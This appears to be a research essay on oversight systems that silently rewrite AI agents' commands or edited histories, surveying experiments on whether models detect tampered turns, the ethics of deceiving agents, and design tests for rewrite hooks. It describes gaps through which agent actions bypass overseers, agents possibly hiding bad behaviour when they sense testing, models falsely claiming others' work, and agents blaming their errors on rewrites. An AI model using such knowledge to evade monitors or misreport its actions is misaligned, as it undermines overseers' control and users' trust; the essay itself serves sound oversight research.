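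A judge model that wasn't told which trials contained a fault then read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the agent read | Trials in which it reported a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| The result of a call that had succeeded | 26.8% |

The 58.8% figure overstates how often agents detect wrong values, because they also report problems when nothing is wrong. If they would have reported a problem anyway in 26.8% of the wrong-value trials, the wrong value itself prompted a report in about 44% of the remaining trials.

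Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but this didn't improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Reasoning models, which reason at length before they act, reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their next action more often.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents' errors usually begin when they first receive false data and accept it before any retry. Between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating something false. An agent that accepts the first result of a rewritten command may therefore never go back to check it.

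Rewrites could be easier or harder to notice than Kraishan's false values. A random change to a number can produce an impossible value, such as more fuel than the tank holds, while a rewritten command returns the real output of a sensible command. But Kraishan's fault happened only once per trial, and an overseer that redirects every path gives the agent many chances to find a mismatch.

An agent can also react to a strange result without suspecting that anyone changed its action. In the RTK case, the agent responded to a false "no match" by searching more widely. Kraishan's measure counts only what agents wrote, so it misses an agent that noticed a problem and worked around it without saying so. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives partial credit for such workarounds in cases where an agent's last action had no effect. An agent gets two points for recognizing the failure in its reasoning and adjusting,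 one for adjusting without mentioning it, and none for carrying on as if the action had worked. A direct test of execution-side rewrites could use the same scale, with a separate score for whether the agent names the overseer as the cause.

### Words the model would not have chosen

Prefill awareness is a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured it with harmless preferences. If they had inserted something harmful, a model might have objected to the content without realizing that the words weren't its own.

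The researchers had GPT-5 write simple either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Each model answered seven rephrasings of every question. For each model, the researchers used only the questions it had answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

They inserted text at the start of the model's reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer followed by the user's request for a final choice. In the main test, the text supported the option the model had not preferred.

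Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. To measure detection, they asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and required it to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. They counted a model as resisting if its final position differed from the one in the inserted text, whether or not it mentioned the text's origin. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

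| Where the inserted text went | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted, but did not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier answer | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never denied having written its own text. The bottom row is closest to a history rewrite because the model reads a finished turn that someone else has changed. Opus detected only 9% of these insertions but returned to its own preference in about a third of cases, mostly without recognizing that the earlier answer wasn't its own.

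Detection and resistance depend on different cues. When another model rephrased the inserted text in its own style, the odds that Opus detected it rose by a factor of 4.7, but resistance hardly changed. When the text argued against Opus's preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, while the odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high.

When Opus wrote the insertions to imitate five of its own genuine answers, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for both kinds of answer. An overseer that removes one flag leaves nearly all the model's wording in place, so this edit would probably be even harder to detect, though nobody has measured this.

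Detection also depended on how the researchers worded the question, and it fell in every setting when the question didn't mention the possibility of a prefill attack. Under the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning, but formatting may explain part of that figure. Of the explanations Opus gave for detecting inserted reasoning, 97% cited an unusual structure, mainly a visible reasoning tag, which Opus rarely writes for casual questions. For inserted openings of answers, it more often cited a voice unlike its own (77%) or claims to tastes and experiences it doesn't have (57%).

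Four of the eight models in this part of the study detected almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Opus, scoring 89% for inserted reasoning, but each model answered its own set of questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

With moral questions and statements about power-seeking, Opus resisted more often, in 87% of the reasoning tests compared with 49% before, but its detection of the inserted text fell to about chance. It usually treated the text as its own mistake, and once said that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree". An agent that finds a changed command in its history might likewise conclude that it made an error.

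### What models disown in longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues also gave models 500 synthetic transcripts that look more like an agent's ordinary work. In each one, an AI agent had misbehaved, for instance by sabotaging research, and the researchers asked the model whether it had produced the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 said it had not in 88% of cases. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus itself had misbehaved in the same way, so they could not compare this figure with a false-alarm rate, and a model that denied producing anything bad would score just as well.

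They did have such a comparison for harmless tasks. They used balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model correctly recognizes its own transcripts and how often it correctly rejects other models' transcripts, so guessing scores 50%. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 scored 80% on transcripts of software repairs but only 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41% on the repairs and 74% on the chats. Opus's score on the repairs fell to 54% when the question didn't mention insertion. These large swings suggest that the models relied on features of the particular transcripts rather than a general sense of what they had written.

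Task success was one of these features. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a software repair as their own if it had worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro read a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed it, and said that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful repairs.

Stray formatting also affected the results. When the researchers reloaded saved transcripts, their software added tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The tags were invisible to a person viewing the transcript, but Opus 4.5 received them and cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own. Removing them changed its answers by 24 percentage points on chats, and by about 9 points in the opposite direction on the repairs. An overseer that rewrites an agent's history could leave similar traces, such as different spacing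 or a missing identifier, even if it imitates the agent's wording perfectly.

In all these tests, someone asked the model about the text. An agent under a silent overseer isn't asked, so another of the study's experiments better shows what developers would see in their logs. The researchers took 198 conversations, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and showed the results to 14 models. When they asked for a probability of tampering, Opus 4.6 did best. It would give a randomly chosen replaced turn a higher probability than an original one about 80% of the time. When they only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

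Even a model that detects a change may not know what changed. Opus 4.6 was the best at judging whether a turn was suspicious but among the worst at picking out the inserted sentences.

### Telling a model that it chose the other option

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) left the model's history intact but made a false statement about it. Fifteen models each compared two AI responses, chose the better one and gave reasons. The next message referred to the choice in one of three ways.

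| Condition | What the next message did | How often models accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Calmly named the rejected response as the one the model had preferred | At most 1.5% for nine models, 4.1% to 33.0% for the other six |
| Pressure | Named the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider | A median of 91.4% |
| Control | Named the choice correctly, without pressure | (baseline for comparison) |

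The pressure figure covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled that condition for the other two. Most models corrected a false account of their choice but then gave up the same choice under pressure, so the high figure reflects compliance rather than forgetting.

The models could catch the false statement by rereading what they had written. To see how much they relied on their stated reasons, Wu repeated the test with a first turn that contained only the choice. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still caught nearly every case, apparently by rereading the two responses.

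A history rewrite removes even more than this test did, because it replaces the choice itself. A model that checks claims against its own earlier words would find the overseer's version in the altered record. The low acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of how well models would detect edited history. Models also accepted the false statement more readily when their preference had been weak, which suggests that agents would be most likely to miss a rewrite when they saw little difference between the two commands.

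People do worse than most of these models on a similar task. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses. In 200 trials, they were then shown the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to point out 91% of these swaps. However, they had to rely on memory, while the models still had their earlier answers in their context.

Psychologists call people's failure to notice such a change choice blindness. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and the researchers secretly handed them the other picture. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. The figure had risen to 30% by the end of the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Measurements of pupil size suggest that some people register a swap without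 reporting it, so a person's silence, like an agent's, doesn't prove that the change went unnoticed.

### Checking words against an earlier intention

A model could recognize text it didn't write in its own turn because the words are unlikely, or because they conflict with what it had been about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers tried to separate these explanations. They showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but filled in a random word as its answer. When asked in the next turn whether they had meant to say that word, models typically called it an accident.

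The researchers then altered the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. They added the pattern that represents the inserted word at the point where the model read the original sentence, before the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident less often, and in the published examples it made up a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The model's judgment therefore depends at least partly on an earlier internal state that works like an intention.

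*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the user's question with one that matched the inserted answer. In four of five topics, this lowered the probability that the model reported a prefill to below 1%.

If agents make the same comparison, they would most easily notice a history rewrite when they had a definite plan. Removing a flag the agent had just decided to use conflicts with that plan, but replacing one harmless option with another may not. This is an extrapolation, because a random word is a much cruder change than an edit to a command.

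G. and Lindsey also found a reaction that doesn't depend on the model's explicit reports. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on one. Trained chat models had entropy three to four times lower when continuing their own text than when reading text from elsewhere. The difference was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Changing only the part of the internal state that tracks surprise didn't change the model's answer about prefilling, so its explicit reports use a different mechanism.

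An agent might thus become less certain after a history rewrite without being able to say that anything had happened. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, whose own words alternate with long stretches of tool output, and they don't know whether the effect holds for them. In related work co-written by Mahowald (2026), large open models could detect that researchers had altered their internal states, but they often couldn't identify what had been added and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

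### What agents do when they suspect a change

Experiments have found that suspicious agents check more, though this often doesn't improve their work, and that they also doubt things that are true.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on web services that return normal-looking but wrong numbers. Without a safeguard, agents gave a wrong answer 74.0% of the time. With a warning attached to the suspect result, they expressed less confidence and many mentioned the warning, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. That fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed "cannot be determined" as an answer. The agents had evidently processed the warning but treated a number as required. Withholding the suspect value cut wrong answers to 1.7%.

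*RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, similarly found that a simple checker made agents notice errors and fetch the data again more often, but helped them complete only slightly more tasks. Checking would probably help even less if an overseer rewrote the agent's actions as they were executed, because the second request would pass through the same overseer as the first.

Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 at the start that some of its turns might contain inserted text, and told it not to second-guess everything. Its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also doubted its genuine answers more often. It moved away from a genuine earlier answer in 12% of the conversations that contained one, up from 1% without the warning.

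Because overseers rewrite only some actions, false alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. If an overseer rewrote 20 of an agent's 1,000 calls, and the agent reported problems at the rates Kraishan measured for wrong and correct values, the agent would flag about 12 of the rewritten calls and about 263 of the others. About 4% of its flags would be right. The real rates for rewrites are unknown, but a general instruction to watch for interference would have to avoid this problem.

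The remaining consequences are conjecture. For example, an agent may undo a history rewrite without detecting it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Opus often went back to its own preference after reading an answer that someone had inserted. In Tallam's design, where the overseer replaces a sensitive identifier with a token, an agent that reverted in this way would write the identifier again in its next call, and the overseer would have to catch it every time.

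An agent that knows about rewriting might also use it as an excuse. Some models already claim other models' work as their own more readily when it succeeded than when it failed. If overseers sometimes change commands, an agent could plausibly blame its own mistake on a changed command, and a developer couldn't rule that out without a log of what the overseer did.

A third possibility is that the agent treats interference as a sign that someone is testing it. Wang and colleagues warn that a model that recognizes tampering could hide bad behavior during an evaluation or infer what kind of overseer it has. Their experiments show that some models can recognize tampering, but not that any model used this ability for either purpose.

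History rewrites could also clash with a security measure. G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's ability to recognize foreign text could help it resist attackers who insert text and present it as the model's own. A model trained to reject such text might also reject an overseer's corrections. An open rewrite would avoid this by telling the model which changes to accept, as long as the notice comes through a channel attackers can't imitate.

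## What honesty toward the agent requires

When an agent doesn't notice a silent rewrite, it ends up with a false belief, which the people who set up the overseer could have prevented with a note. Whether they have deceived the agent depends mostly on whether they wanted it to hold that belief. Either way, the best reason to tell the agent is that agents pass their beliefs on to users, who then act on them.

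### Lying, deceiving and withholding

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) distinguishes lying from deceiving. On the traditional definition, you lie if you make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. You deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deceiving doesn't require a statement. For example, you could lure a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday.

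Withholding information leaves someone ignorant rather than mistaken, as when you hide part of a newspaper so that a friend won't learn of an earthquake abroad. Some philosophers call this deception too. Others object that the friend hasn't formed a false belief.

These definitions were made for people. According to Mahon, you can't lie to robots, goldfish or dogs if you believe they aren't persons. The traditional definition of deception is broader and covers anything that can have beliefs. For anyone who doubts that language models have beliefs, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues that relies on observable behavior. It also adapts the definition to algorithms, calling an algorithm deceptive if it causes a target to accept a false claim as true but doesn't itself operate as though the claim were true.

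The "/tmp" callback fits that description. It leads Claude to accept that the backup is in `/tmp` but sends Claude's later Bash commands to `/tmp/sandbox`, where the backup really is.

A callback has no intentions, so any blame belongs to the developer who wrote it. One way to judge the developer's intent is to ask whether the rewrite would still serve its purpose if the agent found out. A developer who redirects temporary files only wants to confine them, so the redirect would still serve its purpose, and the agent's false belief is a side effect. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent, so this developer may only be misleading the agent. A developer who rewrites an action to keep a hostile agent from trying again is deceiving it, because the rewrite works only while the agent thinks its own action ran.

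That excuse is weaker if the developer knows about the side effect and could easily have added a note. The philosophers Chisholm and Feehan also count it as deception to knowingly let someone acquire a false belief.

### Four cases

| Case | What the agent reads | How the definitions apply |
|---|---|---|
| Execution-side rewrite | Its own command, followed by the output of a different one | Misleading, or deceiving if someone wants the agent to hold the false belief |
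| History rewrite | The overseer's command, presented as the agent's own | In effect, a false statement about who wrote the command |
| Hidden file reported as missing | "No such file or directory" | A false statement that someone wants the agent to believe |
| Rewrite under a standing notice | Any of these, after a warning that the overseer may change calls | Withholding, if the warning changes what the agent believes |

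An execution-side rewrite resembles what philosophers call a palter, a true statement that someone uses to suggest something false. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. The line count of `1204` that Claude received was also correct, but for a different file from the one it had asked about.

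Rewriting the agent's history comes closer to lying. People can make a statement with any sign that has an agreed meaning, such as a nod, and text in a model's own turn is understood to mean "you wrote this". But the history is also the agent's memory, which complicates the comparison. On some accounts, deception has to work through evidence, so a surgeon who implants a false belief by operating on someone's brain hasn't deceived them. An edited history works partly as evidence and partly like the surgery, since it alters the agent's memory.

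Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025), a proposal for when developers should tell AI systems the truth, avoids this difficulty. It would allow researchers to induce a false belief by altering a model's internal activations only where they would be allowed to state the same falsehood in words. If the same rule applied to edited histories, it wouldn't matter whether the edit counted as evidence or memory.

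An overseer can keep an agent from reading a file with or without deceiving the agent. Suppose an agent tries to read the passwords in `.env`. If the overseer returns "permission denied", it withholds the contents but lets the agent know that it isn't allowed to see them. If the overseer returns "no such file", it deliberately gives the agent a false belief. Leaving `.env` out of a directory listing may look like mere withholding, but it also misleads the agent, which normally treats a listing as complete and will conclude that the file doesn't exist.

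With a standing notice, the agent knows in advance that the overseer may change some calls, but not which ones. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that lying requires the speaker to guarantee that the statement is true. On his account, two hardened negotiators who each know that the other misstates his limits aren't lying, because they give no such guarantee. Under a standing notice, tool results likewise come without that guarantee. Finnveden thinks an AI would be uncertain if developers told it that some of its information was false without saying which parts, but he "would no longer consider it deception".

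The notice has to affect what the agent believes. A contract clause the agent never reads doesn't do this, and a notice about tool calls doesn't prepare the agent for edits to its own turns. If the overseer's designers count on the agent to forget the notice, they are still trying to deceive it.

### Reasons to tell the agent

The strongest reason for honesty toward the agent is that a silent rewrite can make an honest agent give the user a false report. Mahon describes a man who falsely says that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction but isn't lying, because he believes it. Claude is in the same position when it reports that the backup is in `/tmp`. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) describes a dispute over whether developers should hold AI systems to a standard of honesty or of truthfulness. Roughly, an honest speaker says what it believes and a truthful one says what is true, so Claude's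 report is honest but not truthful.

A history rewrite can also give the user a false account of how the agent behaved. Suppose an agent writes `git commit --no-verify` and the overseer removes the flag from both the command and the history. If the user later asks the agent whether it tried to skip the project's checks, the agent will read its history and wrongly answer no.

Another reason is that people sometimes need an agent to believe them. An operator may have to warn an agent that the database it is about to erase is live, not a test copy. If the agent has learned that operators routinely alter what it reads, it has some reason to doubt the warning. Finnveden describes AI systems as being in "a very vulnerable epistemic position" because people control so much of their memory and input. One redirected path wouldn't make an agent distrust its operator, and most agents won't remember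 it in the next session, but future models may learn about the practice from documentation, logs and online discussions in their training data.

Finnveden is mainly concerned with a more distant situation, in which an AI has goals that conflict with its developer's and the two could both gain from a deal. For example, a company might offer a model payment for evidence that it is misaligned. The model would have to believe the offer, even though it knows that researchers test it with invented scenarios all the time. He makes three proposals:

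- Developers shouldn't lie to an AI about such deals, or run experiments with fake versions of them.
- They should choose a particular string of text, an "honesty string", and always tell the truth when it is present. The company would filter the string out of users' messages so that nobody else could use it.
- They should compensate AIs that suffer harm by helping people, especially if someone had deceived them about the choice they were making.

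Finnveden thinks an experiment in the "sleeper agents" study, which trained models with hidden bad behavior, would have violated the first proposal. The researchers put the model in a situation too much like a real negotiation and didn't follow through when it confessed.

None of this rules out moving a file to a sandbox, which has nothing to do with a deal. But a silent rewrite could break a deal unintentionally. Finnveden suggests giving a model some real resources, such as computing time, and watching how it uses them. If an overseer silently redirected the model's requests to a dummy service, the researchers would break their promise and the model would receive false confirmation that its requests had gone through. An overseer in such an experiment should therefore refuse a request it can't allow rather than rewrite it.

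The last reason is that AI systems might matter morally. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims can conflict. MINT Lab's research review *AI Welfare* describes a 2025 paper by Long, Sebo and Sims on this tension. The standard safety methods the paper lists include deception that reduces an AI's awareness of its situation.

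This is probably the weakest of the four reasons for redirected paths to be disclosed. Even if Claude has interests, using a different directory for its temporary files seems unlikely to harm them. The argument is stronger when the agent would have chosen differently had it known the truth, or when someone has asked for its trust. Finnveden's example of an especially bad case is begging an AI to trust in people's good hearts and then immediately betraying it.

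*Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best measures protect both people and AI systems, and that the two goals are not opposed. An open rewrite is a modest example, since it spares the agent a false belief and gives the user a correct report.

### What developers have said they will do

Anthropic announced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The document describes the values and behavior the company wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Anthropic hopes future models will see it as "an honest and sincere attempt" to explain Claude's situation and the company's motives. The company also wants to give Claude reasons instead of bare rules, because it thinks a model that understands the reasons will judge new situations better. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether Claude has moral status and that it cares about Claude's wellbeing partly for Claude's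 own sake.

The announcement is about explaining Claude's general situation and doesn't discuss whether tool results are always what they seem. An overseer who shared the preference for giving reasons would favor rewriting an action openly, or refusing it and explaining why. But most people who write callbacks with the Agent SDK are outside developers, and Anthropic's intentions toward Claude don't bind them. The constitution is also written for Anthropic's general-access models and doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialized ones.

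Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. If training achieves this, a developer gains little by hiding a rewrite from Claude, because Claude won't use knowledge of the rewrite to get around the overseer. Anthropic admits that training may fall short, and a developer who worries about that still has a reason to hide rewrites.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops Finnveden's ideas into a much more detailed policy that an AI company could adopt, although it describes itself as a rough note based on a few days' thought. The company would commit to not intentionally deceiving its models in any text between two "honesty tags", with two exceptions. False text may appear between the tags in the initial training data, which would include public discussion of the policy. Researchers may also test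 a model with false tagged statements if the model has to withstand every possible input and has learned not to trust the tags.

Most of the draft is about making the promise believable. Only designated administrators could use the tags, and the company would log every use. A compliance officer would review the log each quarter and publish a report. The company would train its models to tell the real tags from close imitations. It also wouldn't retaliate against employees who reported violations.

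An overseer that edits what a model reads could defeat this system. If it shortens a tagged message to save tokens, for instance, the company can no longer guarantee the message's content, so a company with such a policy would have to exempt tagged text from rewriting. It also couldn't tag ordinary notices about changed commands, because Forethought wants to reserve the tags for rare occasions when an AI might not believe something important. An untagged notice can still be credible, since the draft says that a model shouldn't treat missing tags as a sign of deception.

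### Reasons to stay silent

Finnveden accepts that security can depend on secrecy. He would let developers train models on false information about dangerous weapons, mislead models about the safety measures that constrain them, and test models with fake opportunities to seize power. Silently rewriting a hostile agent's actions is an example of misleading a model about safety measures.

Finnveden himself replies that developers can get most of the benefit even if they admit that some of the information is false. An agent that knows its commands may not run as written still has to guess which ones the overseer will change. The most dangerous AI systems would probably work out anyway that developers use such methods. Finnveden concedes that developers lose some of the benefit by admitting this. The loss matters most when a particular false belief is holding the agent back, such as the belief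 that it has already succeeded. A developer who relies on such a belief should have some other protection for when the agent finds out the truth.

Testing also needs artificial situations. Researchers testing whether agents notice silent rewrites can't announce each one. Those who study how models behave in unusual circumstances need even more freedom. Forethought points out that a model that always has the honesty policy in mind couldn't take part in experiments where it doesn't know it is an AI.

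The usual answer is to keep tests separate from the situations where trust matters. Forethought would let a company hide its honesty policy from a model in some experiments, but would not let it make that model a deceptive offer of cooperation. Finnveden accepts that a company may have to choose, for each model, between testing it on every possible input and being able to communicate with it credibly. The need for tests justifies deception in tests, but neither proposal gives a reason to rewrite silently during ordinary work, when a user is waiting for a real result.

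A more basic objection is that people don't owe explanations to tools. Nobody has to tell a printer that it is printing in draft mode. *Honesty and Its Limits* supports part of this view by arguing that honesty goes with trust, not mere reliance, and so applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. The paper is about honesty in AI systems rather than toward them, but if it is right, it would be natural to doubt that anyone can wrong a mere tool by being dishonest with it.

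If present agents are only tools, this objection defeats the argument from moral status for them, but it doesn't affect the argument about users. Mahon notes that a person who types false answers into a cash machine can be lying to the bank, though not to the machine. Similarly, a developer who knows that an agent will repeat a false result to a user has to justify the falsehood to that user, whatever the agent is.

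Finally, attackers could exploit the notices. If agents learn to believe messages such as "the overseer saved this file in another directory", an attacker can put the same sentence in a web page and lead the agent to a malicious file. Notes in Claude Code have this weakness because they appear next to the tool's result, which may contain text from anywhere.

Forethought's draft and Finnveden's proposal suggest marking genuine messages with something outsiders can't insert and filtering out imitations. An overseer could do the same with its notices. The filter has to cover tool results and files as well as users' messages, since an agent reads all of them. Even without such a mark, a developer can limit the damage from forged notices by following Anthropic's advice to write notices as plain statements of fact. A forged notice could still mislead the agent about a file's location, but the agent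 would have no reason to obey an instruction in one.

### Who answers for a false report

An agent that sincerely repeats a false result isn't lying, so someone else has to answer for the error. Moral responsibility reasonably falls on whoever could have foreseen and prevented the false report, though legal liability may fall elsewhere. For a completely silent rewrite, that is normally the developer who wrote the rewriting rule or the organization that chose to run it. The maker of the agent software shares responsibility if the product offers a way to change a command but no way to tell the agent.

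Under a silent execution-side rewrite, the agent can truthfully say what it proposed and what output it read, but not what ran or where the result is. After a history rewrite, it can truthfully say what ran but not what it chose. The agent doesn't know which of its statements are reliable. Three compromises between silence and full disclosure change this to different degrees.

#### A general notice

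If Claude has read a notice that the overseer may change commands, it can report accurately on the backup by telling the user that it sent a command to save the file in `/tmp`, that the file it read back had 1,204 lines, and that the user should confirm the location before deleting anything. If Claude leaves out the warning and says only that the backup is in `/tmp`, part of the fault lies with its behavior, and therefore with the people who trained and deployed it. The overseer's developer is still responsible for a notice too vague to act on.

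The main weakness of this approach is vagueness. If the notice covers every command, the agent has to attach the same warning to every report, and users will soon stop reading it. Finnveden's sample disclaimer for experiments is a useful model because it combines a general warning with a specific promise. In it, researchers tell the model that not everything it has been told is necessarily accurate, but that they will honor the commitments they list. A developer could warn an agent that paths in Bash commands may change but promise that the overseer never alters file contents or error messages. The agent would then need to qualify only its statements about locations.

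#### Telling the agent later

An overseer can also disclose its changes after a delay, ideally just before the agent writes its final report. The agent may have made poor decisions in the meantime, but it can still tell the user where the backup is and correct anything it said earlier. If the overseer waits until after the report, the user already has a false statement and may have acted on it. Whoever chose the delay is responsible for getting the correction to the user, because the agent may no longer be running.

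Telling a language model that it was deceived may not correct its false belief, because the session that held the belief may be over by then. Forethought's draft offers a partial solution. A company that deceives a model in an experiment would keep the prompts and context so that it could later return to the model in the same state. To do the same, an overseer would need to save the agent's history as the agent read it, along with the commands that ran.

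An overseer could also disclose its rewrites on request, so that an agent that asked "did this command run as I wrote it?" would get a true answer. In an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, researchers offered Claude a deal to reveal whether it was misaligned. They kept their main promises, but the prompt included false statements about how Anthropic trained its models. When Claude asked for more information, Anthropic's model welfare lead explained the full situation. Disclosure on request helps only an agent that thinks to ask, and agents rarely raise the subject of tampering on their own.

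Finnveden also suggests telling some copies of an AI about the deception and giving them a chance to object or negotiate. This might reveal an objection the developers hadn't thought of. But as he acknowledges, a copy with a different prompt may not be a good representative, and it can't correct what another copy has told a user.

#### Telling only the user

Sometimes the user knows about the change and the agent doesn't. In Anthropic's guide to approvals, "Approve with changes" is for a user who approves an action but wants to modify it first. A hook's `systemMessage` is meant only for the user. Claude may then report that the backup is in `/tmp` while a message on the user's screen gives the real location.

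This protects the user from the false report, as long as the user sees the message and connects it to the report. Anthropic notes that whether a `systemMessage` reaches the application's message stream depends on the event, and recommends that developers who need to show hook decisions reliably use a separate log. A user who receives the message and still relies on Claude's version shares the blame, but if the message never arrives, the developer is in the same position as if the rewrite had been silent.

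The agent can't qualify its statements, because it doesn't know they need it, and it may record the false location in places where the user's message won't appear. If Claude writes in the project's instructions that backups are in `/tmp`, a colleague who reads them next month will have only Claude's version. Only the user who approved the change then knows that the sentence is wrong, and that user has to correct it. If the user never saw the change, the developer has to correct it.

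## Building and checking an overseer that rewrites

A rewriting overseer is safest if it makes only a few narrow, tested changes, tells the agent about each one, and refuses any action it can't change reliably. The developer first decides which actions the overseer may rewrite and tests each change, then adds the notices to the agent, the log, the monitoring and the fallback to refusal. Finding out which overseer response works best for a particular agent also requires a trial, since nobody appears to have published one.

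### Deciding what the overseer may rewrite

The first step is to list the permitted rewrites, covering only actions that are better rewritten than refused. Each entry gives the tool, the exact condition for the rewrite, the replacement, and the questions the agent must still be able to answer from the result. The overseer allows or refuses everything else.

An overseer's rewrites are safer when they are small. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, advises people who edit a tool call to change its arguments conservatively. It warns that after a large change the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. For example, if an agent tries to email a customer and finds that the message went to a colleague instead, it may try to email the customer again.

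The developer also needs to know which actions reach the overseer. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and shows which of these a check covers from each position.

| Where the check sits | Routes it always covers | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| In front of tool servers that the agent reaches over HTTP | 1 of 15 | The contents of each request |
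| In front of all tool servers | 3 of 15 | The contents of each request |
| Inside the agent program | 5 of 15 | The tool, its arguments and the session |
| In the operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 | Files, network addresses and processes, but not the tool call behind them |

Five routes bypass every check outside the kernel. They include jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler and processes that keep running after the tool call returns. A kernel-level check covers more routes but has too little information about the agent's purpose to choose a good replacement, so it is better suited to blocking than to rewriting.

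Toyoda and colleagues also built software that runs 15 test actions and compares the overseer's records with activity observed in the kernel. It classifies each action as checked, bypassed or prevented ("prevented" means something other than the overseer's rules, such as a network filter, blocked it). When they combined a gateway with permission checks inside the agent program, the overseer checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. One kernel-level product missed eight of the 15 actions, including all the tool calls, because it monitored only some kernel events. The test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table is based on analysis of the designs.

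"Checked" means only that the action passed through the overseer. In the backup example, `python3 check_backup.py` passes through the "/tmp" callback, but the callback doesn't change the path inside the script. If a restriction has to hold no matter how the agent acts, the developer should enforce it with file permissions or a network block and use rewriting only for convenience.

### Testing each rewrite

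To test a rewrite, the developer makes two disposable copies of the environment, runs the proposed action in one and the executed action in the other, and tries to answer the listed questions from each result. If any answer differs, the agent needs a notice or the rule needs to change.

The tests should include commands that the rule's author didn't have in mind. Anthropic's sample callback replaces text wherever it occurs, and a developer might remove `--no-verify` the same way, but both rules fail on ordinary commands.

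| Proposed action | Executed action | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| `cat /tmp/sandbox/a` | `cat /tmp/sandbox/sandbox/a` | The path is now one level too deep |
| `ls /var/tmp` | `ls /var/tmp/sandbox` | The rule changed an unrelated directory |
| `git commit -m "Clean /tmp"` | `git commit -m "Clean /tmp/sandbox"` | The rule changed a message, not a location |
| `git commit -m "Explain --no-verify"` | `git commit -m "Explain "` | The rule removed part of the message |
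| `git commit -n -m "Fix dates"` | unchanged | `-n` is short for `--no-verify`, so Git skips the checks |

The first fault matters most for open rewriting. If an agent reads in a notice that its file is in `/tmp/sandbox`, it will probably use that path next, and the callback will then redirect the path to the wrong place. A rule should therefore not change a command that already complies.

Even a time limit can mislead an agent. Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, gives a sample hook that puts `timeout 30` in front of every shell command, so `cd build && make` becomes `timeout 30 cd build && make`. On many Linux systems this fails, because `cd` is part of the shell and `timeout` can run only separate programs. The error ends with "No such file or directory", so the agent may conclude that `build` doesn't exist.

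In Claude Code, a hook can avoid this by setting the Bash tool's `timeout` field and leaving the command unchanged. The hook also has to return the other fields because, as Anthropic explains, `updatedInput` replaces the whole input. If it leaves out `run_in_background`, a server that Claude meant to start in the background could block the session.

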